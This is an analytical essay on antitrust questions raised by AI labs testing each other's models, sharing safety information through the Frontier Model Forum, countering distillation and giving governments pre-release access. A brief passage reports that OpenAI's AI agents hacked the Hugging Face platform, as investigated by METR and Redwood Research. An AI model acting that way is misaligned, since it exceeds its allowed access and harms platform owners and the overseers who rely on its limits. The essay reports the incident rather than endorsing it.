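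A dispute that summer showed how easily testing can become part of the competition between the labs. On 1 August Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). It had found that OpenAI's technical staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the GPT-5 launch. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service, which prohibit customers from reverse-engineering its models or using them to develop competing products. OpenAI replied that it had used the API for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations (The Decoder, *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*).

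The dispute helps explain why a lab would hesitate to let a rival test an unreleased model. It cannot explain why the joint tests used released models, because Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access after those tests had ended. OpenAI's staff had reportedly compared Claude with their own models on coding and creative writing as well as on safety questions. All these comparisons can be run through the same API, and a developer may struggle to tell from a question alone whether a rival is checking for danger or planning its next product. The standard terms give the developer some protection when the model is already released, but the labs would probably have had to negotiate special terms for an unreleased one.

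Timing may also have influenced the choice of released models. OpenAI must have had some version of GPT-5 in July, since it launched the model a few weeks later. But an unfinished model can change before release, so results from an early version might have misled readers by the end of August. Released models were also easier to use in a pilot because both teams could already access them.

OpenAI had arranged testing before a launch in 2024, so the practical obstacles were manageable. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model and sent the company their findings before the public release on 5 December. But the institutes do not sell competing models, so OpenAI could share o1 with them without revealing its secrets to a rival or making an agreement with a competitor. The precedent is therefore consistent with both main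 explanations.

Labs sometimes refuse access even when the tester is not a rival. In September 2026, reports said that OpenAI and Anthropic would not let the UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, test new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a new model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Antitrust concerns cannot easily explain refusing a government institute, so the labs must sometimes have other reasons for withholding new models.

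Trade secrets and rivalry would probably have kept unreleased models out of the 2025 exercise even if antitrust law had expressly allowed their inclusion. Antitrust concern may have added to the labs' reluctance, and it could become more important if they ever settled the confidentiality problem. If the labs received clear legal permission and still refused to share unreleased models with each other, antitrust could not have been the main obstacle.

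### The second agreement

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed testing each other again, this time under a legally binding contract. The news site The Information reported the talks on 21 September. The companies and their lawyers had worked on the proposal earlier in the year, according to a Chinese-language summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each lab would have received API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones. Both promised not to keep the other's data from the tests.

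These terms do not show why the labs again tested only released models. Lawyers would negotiate such a contract whether they were worried about antitrust, confidentiality or both. The promise about data would make it harder for either company to train its own models on answers from the other's, which suggests a concern about copying. It would also limit how much information a competitor kept, which an antitrust lawyer would want too.

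Accounts of what happened next conflict. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the negotiations as ongoing. The original headline, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, was in the past tense. Two days after those reports, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had quietly abandoned the deal at the contract stage. His article was commentary for investors, so it is weak evidence that the talks had ended for good.

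By mid-November 2026, neither company appeared to have announced a completed second exercise, and there was no sign that any frontier lab had tested a competitor's unreleased model under a joint safety agreement.

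## Why access to unreleased models and private safety research carries more risk

In November 2025 Felstead warned that safety work between labs could weaken competition if the technical material they exchanged also revealed release dates or pricing plans. In March 2026 he wrote that collaboration on pre-release models and proprietary safety research "may face greater antitrust uncertainty" than the 2025 tests did. He explained why in only a few sentences, and no such case has come before the courts.

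Testing also has greater benefits when the model is unreleased. If a rival's researcher finds a dangerous fault before launch, the developer can fix it before any customer encounters it. A court applying the rule of reason could count that fix as an improvement to the product, so a pre-release test can be lawful even if it carries more antitrust risk than a test of a released model.

An invented example helps show where the harm might come from. Lab A makes 35% of frontier model sales and Lab B makes 25%. Three other developers, C, D and E, make 20%, 12% and 8%. A and B are both finishing their next models, and in March each lets the other test its model for ten working days. Neither promises anything about prices or launches.

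A and B together hold 60% of the market, far above the limit for the agencies' old 20% safety zone. They might have qualified for the separate research zone, which required at least three other independent research efforts, because C, D and E would have met that minimum. If E could not afford to train another frontier model, A and B would have fallen outside that zone too. The agencies withdrew both zones in 2024, but a court can still consider how many serious competitors remain.

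### What an unreleased model gives away

B's testers could learn at least five things about A's next product:

- **That it exists.** A's request for a test tells B that a new model is coming.
- **When it will probably launch.** A model with finished safety training, working tools and customer documentation is close to release. The deadline for B's test report is an even better clue.
- **What it does well.** To find out whether a model could help an attacker break into a network, testers measure how well it finds security flaws. A company that defends networks would pay for the same skill.
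- **Where it is weak.** B's sales staff would like to know which tasks A's model keeps failing, because they could approach the customers who care about those tasks.
- **Sometimes, how A trained it.** The most recent events the model knows about suggest when A stopped collecting data, and its speed gives a rough idea of its size and running cost. Testers learn more if they can read its private reasoning or fine-tune it.

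In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department said they were more concerned about competitors sharing future business plans than historical information, and more about one company's data than about totals that hide each company's figures. Access to an unreleased model raises both concerns because it gives a competitor information about one company's future product. Lawyers writing for Mondaq say that sharing information about training investment and deployment conditions also comes close to breaking antitrust law.

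Most of this information loses its value quickly. Once A launches the model, any customer can see what it does, and B no longer has to guess the launch date. The sensitive period may last only a few weeks, so the labs can reduce the risk by controlling when B's managers see the results.

### When safety research is also product research

Labs cannot always separate a safety method from a commercial one. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, says companies should be free to cooperate on AI safety problems, among which it counts hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact). But a hospital or law firm will also pay more for a model that invents fewer facts. The 2025 tests showed a trade-off between refusing factual questions and getting them wrong. A lab that reduced wrong answers without refusing more questions would have a safer model and a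 considerable sales advantage.

A safety method can also cut costs. Suppose A runs a second model to check every reply for dangerous content. If A learns to train the main model to refuse dangerous requests reliably, it may be able to switch off the second model and save computing power on every conversation. Sharing the method with B would give B that saving along with the safety improvement.

Even failed experiments are useful to a competitor. If A tells B that eight months of work on a technique led nowhere, B can spend those months on something else. This avoids waste, but B also learns what A has been trying to build.

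Research plans are generally riskier to share than finished methods. In 2000 the agencies accepted that partners in a research project may have to exchange technology and know-how, and were more concerned about them sharing strategic plans. If A gives B a working method for detecting when a model lies, B can use it at once, whereas a list of the projects A will fund next year mainly shows B where A will and won't compete.

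### A rival changes its launch plans

The March tests could harm customers most directly by making B less worried about A. Suppose B can launch its next model in April or June. An April launch would cost it an extra $40 million in rushed work and introductory discounts. If B waits until June and A launches first, B expects to lose $100 million in sales. Before the tests, B thinks there is a 60% chance that A would launch first, so waiting has an expected cost of $60 million and B plans to launch in April.

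If the test then shows that A's model is almost ready, B keeps its plan. But the test might show serious faults that will take A months to repair. If B then puts the chance of an earlier launch by A at only 20%, waiting costs $20 million on average, and B will save money by launching in June. Customers get the model two months later and lose the discounts, although nobody at either lab has promised to delay a launch.

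The test could instead make B launch sooner. If B had thought A was far behind, it might have planned a June launch and then hurried after seeing how good A's model was. However, people who favour safety cooperation usually argue that labs are already racing. If they are right, B is already launching as early as it can, and the test can only slow it down. Someone worried about the race might welcome a two-month delay, but the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineers makes it hard to defend the delay in court on the grounds that the labs were competing too fast.

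B's decision to wait would be its own, but the labs did agree to exchange the information. A court could judge that exchange by its effects, as it could with the oil companies' salary surveys.

The labs' best answer is that B also competes with C, D and E. Suppose there is a 50% chance, independent of A's progress, that at least one of them will launch a comparable model before June, and that B would lose the same $100 million if any rival launched first. After seeing the faults in A's model, B would still face a 60% chance of being beaten, because 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. Waiting would again cost B $60 million on average, so it would launch in April despite what it had learned.

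The case would therefore depend heavily on how close the other developers were. B's internal records would also matter. An e-mail such as "A has slipped, so we can relax" would be very damaging. But a plaintiff would have little evidence if the people who set B's launch date never saw the results and the date did not move.

Regular testing would also make a secret agreement to slow down research easier to enforce. The agencies wrote in 2000 that competitors might find it hard to collude over research because companies often do their research in secret, so nobody can easily check whether a partner has kept to the agreement. If A and B tested each other's unfinished models every three months, each could see how fast the other was moving. A standing programme would still find more safety faults than a single two-week test.

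### A rival drops its own safety research

If one lab shares its safety research with another, the second lab might stop doing its own. When antitrust agencies reviewed joint research, they mainly asked whether it made the partners more able or more willing to cut their research efforts, for example by slowing them down.

Suppose labs A and B each have a project to stop models from lying about their work, and each project has an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. If B reads A's research and cancels its own project, the chance falls to 50%, unless B's knowledge improves A's odds. Sharing leaves customers better off only if it raises the surviving project's chance above 75%, or if the money B saves pays for something more useful.

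The other developers also make B's cancellation matter much less. If C, D and E each have a project with the same odds, the cancellation lowers the chance that somebody succeeds from about 97% to about 94%. These figures may be too reassuring because they assume that the projects fail for unrelated reasons, but five labs with similar training methods may all be trying the same idea. Also, if C finds the answer and keeps it secret, customers of A and B will not benefit for some time.

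A could also lose interest in the research. If it has to give every discovery to B, it can no longer win customers by being the safer lab. The agencies were particularly concerned about partners that already dominated a market and whose new research might reduce profits from their existing products. For example, if A and B both earn well from expensive models with costly filters, neither may be keen to develop a cheap model that doesn't need one.

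The labs could reply that sharing a finished method immediately improves products that make up 60% of sales. A plaintiff would have to set the loss of some uncertain future research against that benefit. I expect the labs would win this argument if B had kept its own safety team and remained free to work on competing methods. They would have a harder time if B had closed the team soon after the exchange, and a much harder time if the contract had required B to close it.

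### A shared test keeps others out

A and B's common test might become a common condition for selling a model. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral newsletter, 2026) argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains some influence over when, or whether, a competitor's model can pass it.

The cost alone could keep out small companies. Suppose total sales of frontier models are $10 billion a year, testing costs $6 million per model, and every developer releases four models a year. A would spend about 0.7% of its revenue on testing, E would spend 3%, and a start-up with $50 million in sales would spend 48%. If large customers refused to buy models that hadn't passed, the start-up could not afford the testing, though E probably could.

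A less obvious danger of testing unreleased models is that A and B could learn how their next models score before they choose the pass mark. They could then set it where both will pass and E will fail, or low enough that neither has to make expensive improvements. The second would be closer to what BMW and Volkswagen did. A lab that had seen only its rival's older models could not choose the mark so precisely.

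One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate safety work, but warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The steel producers who packed the vote on plastic conduit are an example.

A common test can also help smaller developers, which may be unable to afford to design their own. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, lists coordination on safety testing among the types of AI collaboration it calls "often procompetitive and socially valuable". If A and B publish the test, explain the pass mark and let anyone sell a model without taking it, E would struggle to show that they had excluded it. As SawStop found, a company has a weak case against a standard that leaves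 it free to sell its product.

A court would want to know who could take the test, what it cost them, and whether the pass mark came from evidence about danger. On access, Abbott, in a passage quoted by CEI, sensibly would deny any special protection to collaborations with "exclusionary access rules lacking technical or investment-based justification". Requiring testers to work in a secure laboratory has an obvious technical justification if the test involves pathogens, but allowing only founding members to use the laboratory probably does not.

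### Three ways to run the March tests

A and B could organise the same tests in ways that disclose very different amounts. The table compares them.

| | Direct access | Restricted team | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests A's model | Twelve B researchers, who then return to their usual jobs | Six B researchers who do no product work | The evaluator's staff |
| What B learns about A's model | Almost everything its researchers notice | Safety findings only | Nothing |
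| Risk that B changes its launch | High | Moderate, or low if B's managers see the findings after A's launch | Low |
| Risk that B drops its own research | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Risk of a shared condition for release | Depends on what the labs agree | Depends on what the labs agree | Potentially higher if customers treat the evaluator's result as a pass |
| Main loss to safety work | Very little | B is slower to apply the lessons to its own models | The labs stop learning from each other |

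**Direct access** is best for finding unexpected faults. A researcher from B who sees a strange reply from A's model can follow it up for days and then check whether B's own model does the same thing. But she cannot forget what A's model was good at when she goes back to work on B's. The labs would also need to explain why they had not used an evaluator. In 2000, the agencies said they would ask whether "practical, significantly less restrictive means" had been available at the time, and would not search for purely theoretical ones. Direct access would be difficult to justify if a competent evaluator had been available in March, but much easier if no outside organisation had the expertise or computing power for the test.

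**A restricted team** follows another of the agencies' suggestions. Their examples were a research collaboration that excluded marketing staff, and companies that let only certain people see sensitive information. Some safety findings will still reveal commercial facts. If B's testers report that A's model completed 14 of 20 steps in a simulated network attack, a product manager at B can tell that the model is also good at long programming tasks.

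The labs can deal with this by sending the reports at different times. A gets the full findings immediately because it needs to fix the model. B's managers learn only that the test has finished, and they get the findings after A's launch. But B's model might have the same fault, and B's engineers would not hear of it for several weeks. An exception for urgent dangers would help if someone outside the product team decides what counts as urgent.

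**An independent evaluator** that reports each developer's results only to that developer gives B no information about A. If A and B hired it separately, they might have no agreement with each other. But they would lose much of the benefit of involving a rival, since A's researchers would never see how B's would have tested the model. The labs could recover part of that benefit by giving the evaluator their own test sets to run on both models. This would involve an agreement between them, but would disclose little about either product.

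Lawyers who think existing law is adequate can point to arrangements of this kind. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. The example supports him on the restricted team and the evaluator, but Felstead's warning fits direct access better. An unreleased model is always more sensitive than a released one, but most of the added antitrust risk depends on who at the rival learns about it and how soon.

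### When the evaluator becomes a channel

An evaluator can unintentionally pass information between labs. Suppose it tells each client the average score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and lab A scored 80 when the average was 70. If A and B are the only clients, A can work out that B scored 60, but if all five developers took part, A can work out only that the other four averaged 67.5. With only two clients, a ranking would also tell each lab whether the other scored higher or lower.

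Scheduling can also reveal confidential information. An evaluator that tells B it has no time in April because "another large model" is coming has more or less disclosed A's launch. Moving staff from one lab to the other carries a similar risk, which is one argument for the proposed bar on working inside two labs at once.

The evaluator's software could also pass secrets between labs. An evaluator might improve its automated tester by training it on conversations with A's unreleased model, much as RealPage allegedly trained its pricing model on landlords' private data. B would gain little commercial information from a tester that had only become better at spotting lies, but if B could find out how A's model behaves by questioning the tester, it would have obtained A's secrets through the software. The appeals court rulings on hotel pricing make this kind of pooling the key fact to check.

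The risk is most serious if the evaluator influences when labs launch their models. Telling lab A privately that its model gives dangerous advice is ordinary testing, but telling both labs that neither should launch before July looks like coordination, particularly if they both comply. A common pass mark can have the same effect if each lab has promised not to launch until it meets that mark, and the evaluator then resembles the mutual auditor of a coordinated pause.

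The evaluator can still send urgent warnings. If it discovers an attack that probably works on every frontier model, it can send a description to all five developers at the same time, without saying whose model it was testing. The recipients need to know how the attack works, but they don't need A's score.

### Trade secrets are a different risk

A's lawyers would also worry about trade secrets, and they might easily confuse that problem with the antitrust risk. A is the victim if B copies its training method, but if both labs use what they learn to compete less, they harm their customers and may both profit.

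A confidentiality agreement therefore protects A much better than it protects customers. It may even increase the antitrust risk, because the two labs would then share information that nobody else can see. Publishing the method would protect customers better, since B would gain no private advantage and smaller developers could use it too, but A would lose its secret.

The same exchange can also carry a high risk of one kind and a low risk of the other. Telling B the launch date reveals nothing about how A built the model, but it is one of the most dangerous disclosures A could make under antitrust law. Giving B a finished training method could give away years of A's work, but customers may well benefit if B uses it to improve its products and keeps doing its own research.

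Trade-secret controls can interfere with safety findings. An October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express cited a person familiar with the labs' past dealings, who said that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. This overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. OpenAI removed non-public information from a report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, on how its AI agents had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that July. The nonprofits stood by their findings and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Neither nonprofit competed with OpenAI, so antitrust is unlikely to explain the redactions.

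### Safeguards and what they cost

Lawyers writing for Mondaq advise companies to define a safety collaboration narrowly, limit the sensitive information they share, keep their decisions independent, and check whether the arrangement might exclude others. If A and B follow this advice, they will have to accept somewhat worse tests.

The labs could limit testing to three subjects agreed in advance, such as pathogens, cyberattacks and deception, and bar questions about general coding ability or running costs. They could then explain to a court why each test was necessary. But a fixed list misses dangers that nobody thought of, and a rival's testers may be well placed to find them. As a compromise, the labs could let testers pursue an unexpected danger if they record why it is relevant to safety.

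**Access controls.** B could limit the test to six people, have them work on computers that A controls, and keep them off B's competing products until A has launched. B would lose six skilled researchers' help on those products during that time, so it might be reluctant to choose its best people. Tight controls can also slow the testers down. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but their investigation took six days over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

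The labs also have to decide what to do with the records. Deleting them, as OpenAI and Anthropic discussed doing in 2026, makes copying harder and stops lab A from studying lab B's test questions afterward. But the labs might later need the records to repeat a test or to prove that nobody asked about prices. They could leave one sealed copy with an independent custodian and delete the rest.

**Review by counsel.** A lawyer can remove a launch date from a report before B sees it, but the review can take up much of the available time. If each follow-up question needs two days of review, ten working days allow only five rounds. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, 2026), by lawyers who developed an earlier legislative proposal on the subject, says that slow reviews can discourage busy researchers from asking for permission at all, and that small companies have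 fewer resources for them. It quotes a 2024 Institute for Law & AI analysis that found cautious legal teams "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees".

Counsel could save time by approving categories of questions before the test begins and reviewing only the exceptions. The labs should also have a written contract, which they need anyway to notify the agencies under the NCRPA and limit any damages. Just Security questions whether this procedure suits fast-moving research, because formal contracts are often impractical. That objection is fair when one engineer needs to warn another about an attack the same day, but it is less convincing for a planned test of an unreleased model, since neither lab is likely to give the other access without a contract.

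Lab A can avoid discussing its release date by giving Lab B a fixed two-week testing period without saying what happens afterwards. Lab B's testers then don't know whether to report a fault immediately or spend another week investigating it. To hide the launch date, Lab A may also have to schedule the test earlier than it would like, when the model is less finished. Some faults could then disappear before launch, and new ones could appear. A short retest by an evaluator would catch some of these changes without giving Lab B access to the model again.

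**Independent release decisions** are the most important safeguard to keep, because a promise to wait for each other's approval would make the test an output restriction. Even a mutual promise to hold every model for 30 days of testing could delay a product that was ready. Just Security raises the same concern about several labs agreeing to give the government longer access before release. A and B can avoid this problem if they test during the time each has already set aside and each decides alone what to do with the findings.

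The drawback for safety is that A can ignore B's findings. If B's testers report that A's model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, A may disagree, or decide that its filters will block them, and launch on schedule. The contract could let B publish its findings, with the dangerous details removed, once the model is on sale. That would give A a good reason to fix the problem before launch, but if A launched anyway, the public would learn of the danger only after people had started using the model.

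## Limited releases and shared data on model copying in early 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving several competitors access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release publicly, so they could look for security flaws in their own software. That same week, news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about companies that copied their models. By June the US government was also asking developers for early access to new models. Congress had not written an antitrust exemption for any of these arrangements.

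### A model for selected customers

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic expected attackers to have similar models soon, so it wanted the owners of important software to fix flaws first.

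The other launch members were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own AI models.

Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic would publicly report what it had learned within 90 days.

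Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the project's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. In October, Anthropic announced that members would move into a larger programme, which any qualifying security team could apply to join.

Glasswing is a partial exception to the labs' habit of keeping unreleased models from competitors. Google was using the model to check software rather than to test the model for dangerous behaviour, but its engineers could still see how well it handled code. The most sensitive period was the several weeks before the announcement, when many partners were already using the model. On 7 April Anthropic published the model's test scores and a long safety report, so its other competitors could learn much of the same.

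### What members tell each other

Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication at the University of Chicago, that Glasswing might violate Section 1. She was concerned partly that dozens of powerful companies would be sharing technical data and best practices in private, and might start to behave alike in the market.

The members' own customers would suffer most from that. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both sell security products, and either could learn what the other planned to build with the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete in cloud computing. If they agreed that none of them needed to repair a moderate flaw in less than 60 days, a customer who wanted faster repairs could not get them from any of the three. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen for a similar agreement.

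The companies do not need to discuss such things to find and fix flaws. The agencies approved of sharing information such as a description of a Linux flaw and instructions for repairing it in 2014, and Congress exempted such sharing in 2015. "Best practices" is a looser category, and Anthropic's list of possible recommendations includes standards for regulated industries, which could affect what companies sell and who can afford to compete.

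Singh gives no example of an improper exchange, so she has shown a risk but not a violation. Her remedy is still sensible. She wants Anthropic to ask DOJ for a business review letter that would limit the exchange to security risks and keep the members' practices from becoming a barrier to smaller companies.

### Companies left out

Singh also worries about companies that did not get the model. Google could use it to secure its browser while smaller browser makers waited, and CrowdStrike gained an advantage over smaller security companies. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also missing from the list, and Singh found the selection criteria unclear. She argues that a court could treat the project as a concerted refusal to deal, in which companies jointly refuse to do business with someone, and that this could be illegal per se.

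Early access was valuable. Representative Seth Magaziner said at a congressional hearing on 4 June that some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him they found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities with Mythos, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. A bank without access may have had similar flaws and no comparable way to find them. Outsiders benefit when a member repairs open-source software they also use, but Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, told the same hearing that developers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had disclosed.

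Anthropic's best defence is that Section 1 applies only if it agreed with someone else to exclude these companies. Anthropic built the model, could lawfully have kept it from everyone, and says it chose the partners itself. A company acting alone can generally choose its customers. An excluded company would need evidence that the partners helped decide whom to exclude, for example that Google joined on condition that other browser makers were kept out. Singh refers to a "collective decision" to exclude outsiders but offers no evidence that the partners took part in one. Anthropic also added about 150 organisations within two months, which suggests that it was not trying to protect the original members.

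That answer does not help with the exchange of information, because the partners did agree to share it. It would also become weaker if members controlled admissions. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. If competing companies sat on its board and voted to reject a rival's application, the rival would have much better evidence of a joint refusal.

Singh also doubts that the danger justified limiting access. She points out that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, and the large-scale harm it feared did not follow. The 10,000 flaws are better evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2, although the count comes from Anthropic. In a Section 1 case, this dispute would matter only after a plaintiff had proved an agreement, because Anthropic does not need a safety reason to limit its own sales.

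### The Forum's information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's six members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share certain safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) later set out its scope. Members can share:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as the methods of someone trying to break into a lab's systems
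- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

A company that receives the information can use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its evaluations or safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum said in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that its procedures ensured antitrust compliance. It did not explain how those procedures worked.

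The limits on use would help the members in court because they tie the exchange to a legitimate purpose. They work best for jailbreaks, which a company can block without knowing anything about a competitor's plans. A report that an unreleased model is very good at cyberattacks is harder to confine to the safety team, because competitors could also infer something about the next product's commercial strengths from it.

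The Forum's limited membership raises a problem similar to Glasswing's. Just Security notes that the Forum includes neither start-ups nor SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. A small lab that learns of a dangerous jailbreak weeks after the leading companies will have a less secure product through no fault of its own. The Forum says it intends to extend the sharing to other frontier developers.

### Identifying distillation and countering it

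Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. It has many legitimate uses. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Chris Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, objects to what he calls adversarial distillation, which a company carries out on an industrial scale and outside the developer's terms of service. He told Congress that the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude this way, according to Business Today (2026).

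A lab may struggle to detect model copying alone, because someone copying three labs' models can spread the requests over thousands of accounts, so each lab sees only part of the pattern. Just Security cites a think tank's list of information that labs could usefully compare, including account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashing turns each prompt into a code, so two labs can check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text.

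On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three labs were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. The next day, Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) described this as an effort to stop the copying. But Business Today's account of the same Bloomberg report said the labs were unsure how much they could legally share and wanted clearer rules from the government.

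Meserole described much more limited cooperation when he testified on 4 June. He said the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Asked again later in the hearing, he repeated that these conversations had not happened because companies did not know what the law allowed.

The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Bloomberg's report describes sharing information to detect copying, which Meserole's testimony allows for, but the words "combat" and "counter" in the headlines imply more. Semafor and Business Today both relied on Bloomberg, so they do not independently confirm any wider cooperation. Meserole spoke only for the Forum, so two labs could have discussed countermeasures directly, although neither the press accounts nor his testimony describes such talks.

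Each lab can also act on shared information without discussing its response. If Anthropic tells OpenAI about a suspicious group of accounts, OpenAI can search its own records and close any that break its rules. In January, Google went further on its own and took down a network that hid its users' locations. A Google executive told the hearing that more than 500 hostile groups had been using the network for purposes including distillation.

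The legal risk rises as the labs give up more of their freedom to make their own decisions. The table shows how existing law probably applies.

| Response to distillation | What the labs have agreed | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One lab closes accounts that it finds by itself | Nothing | Little or none |
| Labs exchange technical signs of copying, and each decides what to do | To share information | Low if they leave out prices, plans and details of ordinary customers |
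| Labs refuse to serve the same customers | To boycott those customers | High |
| Labs all limit new models to trusted partners for the first few months | To restrict output | High, and a court might apply the per se rule |

Labs might want to coordinate limited releases because one lab limiting its release achieves little if a copier can use a comparable model from another lab. Just Security describes forthcoming work by Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress on whether limited releases could help restore the American lead over Chinese models. It acknowledges that coordinating such releases could resemble an output restraint.

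Stopping distillation would protect the labs' sales as well as public safety. The hearing's chairman said that Chinese developers offer models that anyone can download and run at a fraction of the cost of American ones. If American labs jointly made copying harder, some customers might lose a cheap alternative or wait longer for it. The labs could reply that competitors remain free to train models without breaking the labs' terms of service. That argument should be enough to defend exchanging technical warnings, but it is weaker for a joint limit on releases, which would also keep the new models from customers who had copied nothing.

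### Giving a model to the government

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements. Meserole's testimony also refers to May 2026 deals under which the government would review models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release.

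President Trump signed a broader plan on 2 June 2026. Mondaq gives its number as Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed officials to design a voluntary process within 60 days:

1. The National Security Agency's director decides whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
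3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

The public may therefore wait much longer than 30 days, because the partners' early access period follows the government's. The order says it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

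A lab that gives the government 30 days has not made an agreement with a competitor, and it still decides for itself when to launch. This is true even if five labs separately accept the same terms.

Suppose the labs then consider giving the government 30 more days. A lab that waits alone would lose $50 million in sales to its competitors, but if every lab waits, each would lose only $10 million. Each lab might refuse to wait alone but agree to wait if the others did. Just Security uses a similar case to argue for legal protection. But each lab would save that $40 million because the labs had promised not to launch before each other, and customers would wait another month for every leading model. A court could treat that promise as an output restriction even though it gave the government more time for testing.

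The government can reduce the risk by asking each lab separately and keeping the answers confidential. If an official tells Lab A that Lab B will wait 60 days provided A does too, and A accepts, a plaintiff could argue that the labs made an agreement through the official.

### Whether government encouragement protects the labs

The order gives the labs no antitrust exemption. It does not mention antitrust, and it requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". The federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on pollution controls, and DOJ sued them anyway in 1969. In 2020, the medical distributors helping the government respond to COVID-19 still obtained a business review letter from DOJ.

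White House encouragement could still help a lab in practice. DOJ would find it awkward to prosecute companies for doing what the White House had asked, and the request would be evidence that they were not simply trying to raise profits. A customer seeking triple damages or a state attorney general would not face that difficulty. Just Security reports that the Trump administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. The agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security at the time of its article on the bill introduced in July.

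A binding order protects a lab much better, but only for what the order requires. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how officials asked Anthropic in June to withdraw two models voluntarily, after Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak. Anthropic refused, and the government then imposed export controls. Anthropic could not block only foreign users, so it removed public access to both models worldwide. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

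OpenAI, by contrast, accepted a White House request to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved organisations. Customers lost access in both cases, but neither lab had promised a competitor anything. If OpenAI and Anthropic had promised each other that they would accept such requests, they would have had to defend that agreement under antitrust law.

Amazon's warning probably carried little antitrust risk because companies can generally ask the government to act, even against a competitor. The steel producers could not rely on that principle because they had packed a vote at a private association.

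Companies can still be left out when the government selects trusted partners. A witness from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told the June hearing that the order could give the best security tools to companies in good standing with the administration and leave others vulnerable. A rejected company would have a weak claim against the lab under Section 1 if the government alone made the decision, but a better one if existing partners had helped draw up the list.

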